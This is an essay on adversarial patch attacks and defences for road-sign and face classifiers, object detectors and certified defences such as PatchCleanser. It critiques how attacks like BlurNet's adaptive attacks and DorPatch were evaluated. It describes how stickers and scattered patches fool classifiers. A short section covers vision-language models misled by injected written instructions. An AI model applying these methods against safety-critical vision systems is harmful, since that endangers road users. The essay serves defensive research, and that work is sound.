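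In an early test, Raju and Lipasti made stickers to fool an undefended network, then tried them on networks that used blurring as a defence. The stickers changed the label on 90% of signs when the network had no defence, 67.5% when a 5 by 5 filter blurred the image, and 17.5% when a filter of the same size blurred the feature maps. Blurring the feature maps also reduced accuracy on clean stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

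To recover some of that accuracy, the researchers trained networks to do their own smoothing. One version keeps the extra filter but learns its weights, with a penalty that pushes them towards similar values, as in an ordinary blur. Another has no extra filter and penalises the total variation of each feature map $F$ during training:

$$TV(F)=\sum_{i,j}|F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}|+|F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}|$$

The sum is small when neighbouring values are close, so the network learns first-layer filters that respond smoothly. A later version uses Tikhonov regularisation to penalise high frequencies in the maps directly.

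### The adaptive attacks on BlurNet

Raju and Lipasti then attacked each version with full knowledge of it. For networks with an extra filter, they restricted the pattern to low frequencies. For the others, they added the training penalty to the attack's loss, so that the search favoured patterns that left the feature maps smooth. Each attack tried to make the network output one particular wrong sign, and the table gives the highest success rate across these targets.

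| Version | Ordinary white-box attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | |
| 3 × 3 filter | 55% | 52.5% |
| 5 × 5 filter | 47.5% | 75% |
| 7 × 7 filter | 30% | 20% |
| Total variation, strong penalty | 17.5% | 20% |
| Total variation, weak penalty | 30% | 25% |
| Tikhonov, high frequencies | 10% | 47.5% |

The Tikhonov version looked best under the ordinary attack but was one of the worst under the adaptive attack. Raju and Lipasti concluded that the model with the strong total-variation penalty was the truly robust one, with an attack success rate of 20%.

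The 20% figure may not be the most an attacker could achieve. In three of the six rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests it was not searching well. The researchers noticed this for the 7 by 7 filter, and restricting the pattern to even lower frequencies raised success from 20% to 35%.

The size of the changes is also suspicious. Against the strong total-variation penalty, the ordinary attack changed the image by an average of 22% of its ℓ2 norm, but the adaptive attack changed it by only 4%. A sticker can be any colour, so the attacker had no need to keep the changes this small. The added loss term is lower when the feature maps are smooth, and changing the sign very little is an easy way to keep them smooth. Much of the optimisation may have gone into lowering that term instead of fooling the classifier.

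Raju and Lipasti's adaptive results give a lower bound on the attack's success, as any attack does, not the upper bound they describe. They presented the work at a conference workshop in July 2020, apparently without public reviews, so the 20% rests on their own attacks.

### Eight signs out of forty

The test set contained 40 pictures of stop signs, so a 20% success rate means eight signs. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent images, a common 95% interval is

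$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With $\hat p=0.2$ and $n=40$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The undefended network failed on 36 of the 40 signs, which gives an interval of about 77% to 96%. BlurNet therefore reduced failures against these attacks, but the test is too small to separate its better versions, since 17.5% and 20% differ by only one sign.

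The interval accounts only for chance in which signs the researchers tested, not for a better attack or an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Someone who just wants a car to miss a stop sign can try every wrong label on each sign and keep whichever pattern works. Averaged over the target labels, the adaptive attack on the best version succeeded 8.33% of the time, or nearly 60 times in total. This attacker would still succeed on 20% of signs if those successes all fell on the same eight signs, and could succeed on as many as 100% if they were spread out.

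BlurNet's advantage over a general-purpose defence is also uncertain. Raju and Lipasti trained another network on ℓ∞-bounded attacks of up to 8 out of 255, a method not designed for stickers. With the attacker's most successful target, the total-variation attack fooled this network on 27.5% of signs and BlurNet on 20%, a difference of three signs. Averaged over all targets, the attack succeeded slightly less often against the general-purpose network (5.85%) than against BlurNet (8.33%). The comparison favours the general-purpose network a little, because the attacker was trying to evade a smoothing penalty which that network didn't have.

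### The attack that BlurNet was not built for

Raju and Lipasti also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step ℓp-bounded attack. It succeeded 100% of the time against both the undefended network and every version of BlurNet. Smoothing offers little protection here because an attacker who can alter the whole image doesn't need isolated spikes.

But a result of 100% at one attack strength is not very informative. The changes averaged 44% to 53% of the image's size, about twice as large as those in the ordinary sticker attacks, and few networks of any kind would withstand that. BlurNet might still have helped a little against fainter changes. A tester could check this by lowering the limit until the undefended network began to recover and seeing whether BlurNet recovered at a higher limit.

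Raju and Lipasti claimed only that BlurNet is robust to RP2 stickers. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule on attacks outside the threat model, the PGD result does not refute that claim, though it does show that BlurNet has limited use. It would refute anyone who cited their work as evidence that BlurNet makes a sign classifier robust in general.

The adaptive attacks are harder to classify. Raju and Lipasti say these fall outside the RP2 threat model because changing input pixels is not the same as putting stickers on an object. This can't be right for the total-variation attack, which changes how the attacker searches for a pattern but still puts the pattern on the same stickers. A useful threat model limits the changes an attacker can make, not the method of finding them. If it consisted of one algorithm, every improvement to that algorithm would fall outside it, and no new attack could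 refute the claim.

Their comment is fairer for the low-frequency attack. The published formula confines the pattern to the stickers and then filters out its fine detail, and this filtering would spread some of the pattern onto the surrounding pixels. The average change was 54% of the image's size with the 5 by 5 filter, compared with 19% in the ordinary attack. So the 75% success rate may depend partly on changes that no sticker could make. Confining the pattern to the stickers again after the filtering would show whether it does.

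The practical importance of the PGD result depends on whether an attacker with physical access to the sign could do something similar. An attacker could at least try, since Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that covers a whole sign as well as separate stickers, and Kurakin and colleagues showed that some faint, widespread changes survive printing. A poster optimised against BlurNet would be a more useful test than PGD on image files, because it could use broad, gradual patterns and still be a physical attack.

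### Training on one attack and testing on another

Defences designed for digital attacks can fail in the same way against physical ones. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* measured this failure, and the failure of defences designed for physical attacks against digital ones, on two tasks: reading American road signs and recognising ten people's faces.

The researchers tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing, two standard defences against ℓp-bounded attacks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The researchers simulated the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues on photographs of faces. The best adversarially trained network had under 40% accuracy against strong versions of this attack, and below 70% on clean faces. Randomised smoothing had below 20% accuracy even against fairly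 weak versions.

To check whether these networks had learned any robustness, the researchers tested them on the ℓp-bounded attacks they were designed for. The networks did much better, so the problem was the mismatch between the training attack and the test attack.

Their own defence trains the network on adversarial rectangles. For each training image, the algorithm slides a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it does the most harm, then fixes it there and runs PGD on the pixels inside it. A faster version uses the gradient to pick out a few promising positions and tries only those. The rectangles cover about 5% of a sign image or 10% of a face image. The training doesn't use the shape of a pair of glasses or the layout of the stop-sign stickers.

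The table gives accuracy under attack. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks saw changes of up to 16 out of 255, introduced gradually.

| Training | Signs, stickers | Signs, every pixel by up to 8 | Faces, patch over 10% | Faces, every pixel by up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 24.7% | 41.2% | 1.7% |
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 42.5% | 86.8% | 34.4% | 83.8% |
| On rectangles | 88.5% | 42.8% | 97.8% | 1.1% |

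Each defence is far better at its own task. Another rectangle-trained network, trained with fewer attack steps, reached 90.5% on the stickers, compared with 62.5% for randomised smoothing. The sticker test, like BlurNet's, used only 40 stop signs, so the interval around 90% is about 77% to 96%. Even the low end is well above the 42.5% for ℓ∞ training.

The designers say that rectangle training is largely unhelpful against ℓ∞ attacks, which is true for faces but too pessimistic for signs. On faces, the rectangle-trained networks were in some cases slightly worse than the ordinary one, and all of them had 0% accuracy once the limit reached 8. On signs, rectangle training raised accuracy at a limit of 8 from 24.7% to 42.8%, and to 46.9% with the faster search, but the benefit had nearly gone at a limit of 16. The attack took only 20 steps, so a longer one might also have reduced the benefit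 at 8. How much one kind of robustness carries over to another depends on the task, so a tester can't assume that a result on road signs will hold for faces.

A defence can also do harm outside its stated setting. Against a patch covering 5% of a face image, the ordinary network kept 80.7% accuracy, while the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 48.3%. Using ℓ∞ training as a general precaution would have made the face recogniser much easier to fool with a sticker.

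### Departures in shape and size

A patch attack can also differ from the patches used in training. The same researchers tested their networks, which were trained on rectangular patches, against a triangle, a heart, and a combination of triangles and a circle. The networks resisted these shapes well, which supports the idea that they had learned to cope with a blocked-out area of any shape.

For faces, one network trained on rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels and another on squares of 70 by 70 pixels, each covering about a tenth of the picture.

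| Patch size, share of image | Ordinary training | 100 × 50 rectangles | 70 × 70 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Both networks coped with patches half as large again as those in training, then deteriorated quickly. Someone who tested only up to 15% would have no warning of what happens at 25%. The network that did better at 20% did worse at 25%, so even the choice between them depends on how large a patch the attacker can use. (A patch covering a quarter of a face may hide features that any recogniser needs, so some of the fall is probably unavoidable.)

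### Training for several kinds of attack

If training on each attack helps mainly against that attack, the obvious remedy is to train on several. Suppose the allowed changes form sets $S_1,\dots,S_k$, such as all faint changes and all small patches. One way is to find the worst attack in each set and train only on the one that does the most damage:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

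$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its loss. Another method trains on all $k$ attacks and averages their losses. Both methods require an attack from every set for each training image, so the computation grows with the number of sets.

Tramèr and Boneh tried both methods with several ℓp norms and with spatial changes such as rotation. None of the resulting networks was as robust to each attack as a network trained against that attack alone. This agrees with the trade-off they had proved.

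*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on patches combined with faint changes to the image, then tested them against AdvTexture and AdvCaT, the clothing attacks mentioned earlier, which cover most of a person's body. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patch, the detectors became less robust to both patches and clothing, possibly because such a large patch hides most of the object.

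Their method, Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training (PBCAT), instead puts two changes on the same training image:

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\ x)+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

The faint change $\delta_g$ covers the whole image. The stronger change $\delta_p$ sits in a square at a random position on an object and can change each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255. PBCAT divides the square into 64 smaller ones and measures the gradient in each. The mask $M$ keeps the half with the largest gradients, where the detector is likely to be most sensitive. The method reuses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the training step, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

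Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector this way and attacked it and its competitors adaptively, with full access. The scores are average precision (AP) for detecting people. AdvPatch is a square patch. The clothing was on computer-rendered people.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
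| Training on square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Training on square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Of the ten defences that did not use adversarial training, Jedi, which removes patches, protected best against AdvPatch but gave almost no protection against clothing. None of the ten scored above 6.0 on either kind of clothing. Adversarial training on faint changes did much better, although it was not designed for physical attacks. In this case, the defences labelled as physical worked against a narrower range of attacks.

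PBCAT was well ahead on all three attacks, and its score of 95.4 on clean images was within a point of the undefended detector's. Its advantage on AdvTexture is about 30 points. (Li and colleagues give 63.3 instead of 60.2 in another table, for what seems to be the same model.)

The score in the fourth row is slightly lower than with no defence, which is strange because training on square patches should help at least against a square patch, as rectangle training did for classifiers. The training run may have gone badly, in which case the result is poor evidence that patch training can't help detectors.

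The third and fifth rows suggest a trade-off. Adding square patches to the faint changes raised the AdvPatch score by nearly 17 points and lowered the AdvCaT score by 20. The two detectors came from different projects with similar training methods, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, a designer who looked only at AdvPatch would have called the addition a success. Choosing the sensitive parts of each patch more than restored the robustness to clothing.

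### Was the attack really unforeseen?

Li and colleagues describe the clothing attacks as unseen because PBCAT does not train on them, but they also used those attacks to compare design choices. With 16 sub-patches instead of 64, the AdvPatch score was slightly higher, at 78.3, but the clothing scores fell to 50.8 and 46.2. When every pixel was its own sub-patch, AdvCaT rose to 59.4 and AdvTexture fell to 20.4. The final setting of 64 is a sensible compromise among these three attacks but may work less well against a fourth. A stricter test would hold back one attack until the designers had fixed every setting.

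Results on other detectors give some idea of how far the compromise carries over. With the FCOS detector, PBCAT scored 55.1 on AdvTexture and 26.0 on AdvCaT. With DN-DETR, a newer design, it scored 16.8 on AdvTexture and 56.8 on AdvCaT. PBCAT beat training on faint changes in all these comparisons, but its weakest score is a better guide to how broadly it protects than its strongest. Training on faint changes again did harm in one case, lowering FCOS's AdvPatch score from 53.9 without a defence to 29.9.

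For physical evidence, Li and colleagues ran the detector on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing. It found them in most frames, but the paper gives no rate, and nobody had designed the clothing to fool this defence.

### When the conditions change instead of the attacker

An attack can leave the stated setting without any ingenuity from the attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined ten patches with three kinds of random image noise, such as a poor camera might produce. The patches came from earlier work and targeted three older classifiers. The table gives accuracy for four of the ten classifiers tested, with the range across the three kinds of noise.

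| Classifier | Clean images | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 1.6–3.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5–19.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8–68.2% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 64.2–67.0% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of combining noise with a patch, because the comparison has no column for noise alone. Noise reduces accuracy by itself, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the combination. The attack success rates are better evidence. On ResNet-50, the rate rose from 7% to about 30% when Kumar and Agarwal added noise and kept the patch the same. They seem to count only cases where the classifier gave the patch's intended label, which random noise alone would seldom produce. A patch that looks harmless in clean test images may therefore be dangerous in bad conditions.

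Kumar and Agarwal also trained patch detectors on one patch at a time and tested them on the other nine. Each detector used an existing network to describe the image and a simple classifier to decide whether it contained a patch. Detectors using VGG16, an older convolutional network, did best on patches seen in training, scoring close to 100%, but those using a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design, did better on unseen ones. Choosing a detector by its score on familiar patches would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for unfamiliar patches. Zheng and colleagues had found similar failures on unfamiliar patches in their benchmark of defences for object detectors.

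### Attacks made of words

Classifiers and detectors return only labels and boxes. Some newer systems for robots and vehicles use vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Because these models can read, an attacker can give them written instructions.

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, built a platform for testing such models on physical scenes, including driving, grasping objects and judging whether a robot has finished its task. They ran 12 kinds of attack on 13 models, using 832 questions about pictures. The attacker had no access to the models, prepared each attack in advance and had only one attempt. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a wrong answer.

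The models got about a third of the questions wrong even without an attack, and the attack success rates appear to include those errors. The attack closest to a patch, the only one confined to selected regions of the picture, also had a success rate of about a third, so on average it had almost no effect. Misleading text in an additional image raised the error rate to about half, and instructions added to the written question raised it to nearly two-thirds. Faint changes across the whole picture mostly produced error rates between those of the regional attack and the written instructions. Larger models were not reliably safer, nor were those with extra training in physical reasoning.

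The weak result for patches does not show that these models resist them, because an attacker with full access or several attempts might do much better. The text in an additional image was only slightly more effective than blending the scene with a picture of the intended mistake, which raised the error rate to about 45% without any optimisation.

A physical-only defence that relies on a patch detector may miss printed instructions. Defences such as LGS, Jedi and PAD look for sharp contrast, disordered pixels or objects that don't fit the scene. A neatly printed sentence on a wall or a box may have none of these features, and a person would take it for an ordinary notice. Removing all text would not solve this, because a driving system needs to read road signs.

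Lou and colleagues, however, supplied their instructions in the question or as a separate image, not as printed sentences in a scene. Both routes require access to the system's inputs, so under Carlini and colleagues' rule these successes do not refute any claim about patches. They are a good reason to test whether the model follows printed instructions placed in front of the camera. An attacker who can put up a sticker can also put up a notice, so anyone making a claim about "physical attacks" on a vision-language model has to specify whether it covers printed instructions.

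### How to report tests outside the setting

A designer who runs such tests should report the results beside the main claim without combining the two into one score. An average over stickers and PGD would have no clear meaning, because it would depend on how many attacks of each kind the designer tried. Leaving the failures to an appendix is a smaller fault, though a typical reader will probably miss them there. Raju and Lipasti put BlurNet's PGD results in supplementary material, and the tests of rectangle training against ℓ∞ attacks are in an appendix.

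Each result needs to be compared with the undefended model's score under the same attack. BlurNet failed 100% of the time under PGD, but the undefended network did no worse, so the failure rate alone does not show a fault in the defence. Against a small patch, a defended model's 48.3% accuracy was well below the ordinary network's 80.7%, so it is not evidence of partial protection. Testing several attack strengths also helps, from one the undefended model withstands to one that defeats every model, as the results for larger patches on faces show.

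Designers should report whether the attacker adapted to the defence and at what stage they first used the attack. If the attack influenced any of the defence's settings, they should not call it unforeseen. A defence's failure under a weak, unadapted attack from outside the stated setting is still informative, but a success can support a wider claim only if the attacker put as much effort into adapting as a success within the stated setting would require.

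## Guarantees against patches of limited size

Unlike a failed attack, a proof can rule out every attack in the attack set, including those nobody has thought of. Such a proof is very hard to get for most threat models, but limiting the attacker to a patch of bounded size makes it much easier.

A square patch 5 pixels wide fits into a 32 by 32 picture in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and each position leaves 999 of the 1,024 pixels unchanged. A computer can check the positions one by one, but the patch's 25 colour pixels have $256^{75}$ possible settings, which is too many to check individually, so the proof has to cover all of them together.

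### Bounding every neuron

After breaking LGS and DW, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which earlier researchers had developed for ℓ∞-bounded attacks. IBP starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and calculates the limits for every neuron, layer by layer. For a given patch position, the limits are 0 and 1 for pixels inside the patch, while both limits equal the original value for pixels outside it.

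If a layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, and its inputs lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, its outputs lie within

$$W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2}+b\ \pm\ |W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2}$$

The first part is the output for the midpoints of the inputs. The second uses the absolute values of the weights, because uncertainty about an input widens the output range whether its weight is positive or negative.

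Suppose a picture has three pixels, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a single neuron gives them weights of 1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. The classifier reports a stop sign whenever the neuron's output is positive, and here the output is 1.4. A patch on the first pixel can set it to any value from 0 to 1, a range with a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.5. The output's midpoint is then 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.0, and its half-width is 0.5, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A patch on the second pixel gives a range of 0.2 to 2.2, and one on the third gives 0.6 to 1.6. The lowest value is 0.2, so no one-pixel patch can change the label. A patch over the first two pixels gives a range of −0.7 to 2.3, and the proof fails because this range includes negative values.

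A real classifier has a score for each class. The proof succeeds if, for every wrong label $y$,

$$\min_{l\in L}\big(\underline{z}_{\text{true}}(l)-\overline{z}_{y}(l)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

where $L$ is the set of patch positions. Even in the worst position, the lowest possible score for the right label has to be at least as high as the highest possible score for any other.

With one neuron the limits are exact, so the two-pixel attack exists (the attacker blackens both pixels). In a deeper network the limits are usually too wide. If two neurons copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean an attack exists. To narrow the limits, Chiang and colleagues trained their networks on the worst-case margins instead of the ordinary scores.

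Training on every patch position takes a lot of computation, because the number of positions grows roughly with the square of the image's width. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, training small networks this way took about 46 hours of GPU time on average. Using ten random positions per step took less than an hour, but certified accuracy fell from 22.0% to 18.6%. Sampling positions also made it possible to train a larger network, which reached 30.3% certified accuracy after about 15 hours with 20 random positions per step. Training it on every position would have taken about 15 days. The final check still covered every position. Chiang and colleagues thought that their method was unlikely to work at the scale of ImageNet.

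### Limiting the patch's reach

IBP lets a patch's effect spread through the whole network and tries to bound it at the end. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) instead limits how far the effect can spread. Each feature in a network's last feature map depends on a region of the image, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, this region is 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so even a small patch can influence most features. PatchGuard uses networks such as BagNet-17, whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide.

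If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring fields are $s$ pixels apart, the patch can affect a square window of features at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features wide. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image. With 17-pixel fields spaced 8 pixels apart, $w$ is 6, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the 676 features.

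An ordinary network averages the evidence that each feature supplies for each class, so a few very large values can decide the result. PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for each class, deletes that window and adds up the rest.

The deletion makes the proof possible. Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the attacker's window and $e$ the evidence inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence, so the deleted amount $e'$ is at least $e$, and the remaining total is

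$$t+e-e'\ \le\ t$$

The final evidence for the wrong class can't exceed $t$, however large the attacker makes $e$. The attacker can also erase the evidence for the right class under the patch, and PatchGuard then deletes the strongest remaining window. PatchGuard certifies the image if the right class still has more evidence than every wrong class for every patch position.

Suppose there are four features and the window is one feature wide. The evidence for the right class is 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the evidence for a wrong class is 1, 1, 0 and 0. An attacker who controls the first feature can raise the wrong class's evidence there to 100, but PatchGuard deletes the 100, leaving a total of 1. The attacker can also reduce the right class's 4 to zero. PatchGuard then deletes a 3 from the right class, which still wins by 5 to 1. The right class also wins if the attacker controls any one of the other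 features instead.

PatchGuard loses accuracy because small receptive fields capture little context. Without any defence, BagNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

### Covering the patch

*PatchCleanser* works with any classifier because it covers parts of the image instead of changing the network. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the default settings give 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide. At least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

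PatchCleanser first classifies the image once under each of 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each prediction that disagrees with the majority, it keeps the mask that produced it and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all of these two-mask predictions match the minority label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

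An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. That takes 666 predictions. The proof depends on a simple fact: once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. PatchCleanser therefore can't return a wrong label at any stage:

- The 36 predictions can't all be wrong, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right label.
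- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the right label.
- If the majority is wrong, the right label is in the minority. The mask that produced it by covering the patch gives the right label with every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns that label before it falls back on the majority.

The table compares the three methods, using the best published version of PatchGuard for each dataset. Patches cover about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and 2% of an ImageNet image.

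| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: certified | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 47.8% | 30.3% | | | |
| PatchGuard | 84.6% | 57.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, set for speed | | | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy, and its own clean accuracy is less than a percentage point below that of the same classifier undefended. Its main drawback is that it is slow, which matters in a car, where the camera may deliver a new frame every 33 milliseconds. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), strong certified defences usually need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

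### Results from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser remained the standard for comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified defences to images with several labels, calls it the state of the art for images with a single label, and *CertMask* (2025) uses it as the leading baseline.

The most relevant new result for physical attacks comes from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), which applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for one network and 4.8% for another, because the classifiers often failed when a mask hid part of the sign. Training them on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The original PatchCleanser experiments also trained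 on masked images by default, so much of this gain may come from restoring a step that the baseline lacked. The test used 2,000 images, and each network was trained only once.

Some defences prove only that a successful patch will set off a warning. This is easier to prove, and their certified accuracy is usually higher. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, reached 74.3% on ImageNet in the PatchCleanser experiments. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents a newer method that certifies almost every image it labels correctly. But an attacker can make these defences raise alarms continually, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

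Object detectors need a different guarantee, because a patch can hide an object without changing any label. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), DetectorGuard was the first defence with a proof against such hiding attacks. It compares the detector's boxes with the output of a robust classifier and raises an alarm if an object seems to be missing. ObjectSeeker masks large parts of the image in turn, runs the detector on what remains and combines the boxes. Both defences scored modestly in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, but those scores come from one fixed attack and don't measure the guarantees. Neither guarantee covers a patch that makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

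### What the proofs leave out

The designer has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. The proof needs only this upper limit, so it can hold even though, as *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) objects, nobody knows the size of a real attacker's patch. A generous limit lowers certified accuracy fairly little. Preparing PatchCleanser for a patch covering 3% of the image instead of 2% lowers its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 59.0%, though accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. If the limit is too low, a larger patch can stick out from under every mask, and the proof no longer applies.

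A guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. A proof for a square patch covers any patch that fits inside the square, but a long thin strip may not fit even if its area is smaller. PatchCleanser can cover every rectangular patch up to 1% of the image by using masks of six shapes. On 500 ImageNet images, this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

Several small patches are harder to defend against than one large patch. In the same test, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches. The computation also grows quickly with the number of patches, because the defence needs a mask for each one. With 36 mask positions, checking one image takes about 198,000 predictions for two patches and 25 million for three. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues come in several separate pieces, so the single-patch result for traffic signs doesn't cover them.

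The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays unchanged. If an attacker adds a faint pattern to the rest of the image, covering the patch no longer removes all the attacker's changes. An ordinary sticker may violate this assumption even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. Its shadow and the camera's compression can change neighbouring pixels, which a slightly larger mask would cover. But a very bright sticker might make the camera darken the whole picture, which no mask would cover.

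Finally, a certificate applies to one labelled test photograph, not to the object in it. Certifying a picture of a sign at 20 feet does not guarantee that the defence will hold on a picture of the same sign at 40 feet. *PatchCleanser* acknowledges that certified accuracy only estimates how often the defence will hold in use and cannot guarantee that it will hold on any particular new image.

### An attack outside the premises

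*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that targets the assumption of a single patch. The attack scatters its pattern over the image in small pieces, so that no mask of reasonable size covers them all. It repeatedly blanks out parts of the image while optimising the pattern, so that the pattern works even when some pieces are hidden. The attacker knows the classifier but not PatchCleanser's settings.

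DorPatch reduced PatchCleanser's accuracy to 10.2% by altering 3% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture. Accuracy stayed at about 89% under two attacks that used a single patch of the same total area. Scattering alone isn't enough to cause such a large drop, since accuracy was 56.4% under RP2 stickers and 86.7% under DorPatch without the blanking-out step. Giving PatchCleanser two masks at a time raised accuracy under DorPatch only to 16.3%, although this test used just one of the two rounds of masking.

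DorPatch also worked when He and colleagues tested it in print. They printed two pictures of street signs, pasted them on a wall, and stuck on cut-out pieces of the pattern, which covered 12% of each picture. In 1,000 phone frames, accuracy with PatchCleanser was at most 2.4%, compared with up to 91.4% against a single printed patch of the same area. The test used only two pictures, photographed from 40 and 70 centimetres away, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed on a road. Preparing the DorPatch pattern took about half an hour, compared with five minutes for the single patch.

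None of this breaks the proof. Breaking it would require changing the label of a certified image with one patch of the permitted size. The proof is short and easy to check, so a successful attack would probably mean a programming error, such as a mask one pixel too small. *PatchCleanser* argues that certified accuracy makes adaptive attacks unnecessary. That is mathematically correct, but attacking the certified images would still be an easy way to test the code. A permitted patch that changes the label of an uncertified image also leaves the proof intact, because the proof never covered that image.

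DorPatch is outside PatchCleanser's threat model, so by the usual rule it does not refute the claim about a single patch. But an attacker who can put up one sticker can also put up twenty, so DorPatch does refute any claim that PatchCleanser stops stickers in general.

He and colleagues also report that PatchCleanser "certified" the wrong label for 49.8% of the attacked images with the 3% pattern. They ran the certification check on the attacked image and counted a success when all the masked predictions agreed on the wrong label. The theorem requires a clean image and its true label, so these are not valid certificates. But someone might well use agreement as a sign of trust in a deployed system. This would be reasonable against a single patch, because at least one of the agreeing predictions comes from an image with the patch fully covered, but it is unsafe against scattered patches.

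*MRCert* (2026) deals with certification after deployment, when the image may already contain a patch. One of its measures, round-trip certified accuracy, counts a clean image only if every patched version would keep the right label and pass certification. This is stricter than ordinary certified accuracy, but it still covers only the patches in the threat model.

### Why a lower score can be stronger evidence

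Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. A defence with high accuracy under one attack can therefore be less robust than a defence with a lower certified accuracy. In Chiang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, DW had 59.3% accuracy under an attack that ignored it, and a small IBP network had 24.9% certified accuracy. DW's accuracy fell to 15.6% when the attack took it into account. No attack limited to one patch of that size can reduce the IBP network's accuracy below 24.9%.

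The same IBP network had 29.1% accuracy under attack. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between 24.9% and 29.1%, subject to some sampling error because the attack used only 400 images. For DW, the test shows only that robust accuracy is at most about 15.6%.

Despite the stronger evidence for IBP, anyone who expects few attacks would be better off without it. The network classified only 33.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 66.5% for undefended networks.

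A low certified score is also weak evidence that a defence is bad. On traffic signs, the network for which PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images was still 72.8% accurate when PatchCleanser defended it against an actual patch attack, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. After training on masked images, the range was 53.5% to 80.9%. The attacker had designed the patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might lower the upper figures, but it could not lower the certified ones.

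## Whether a narrow threat model is a good basis for a claim

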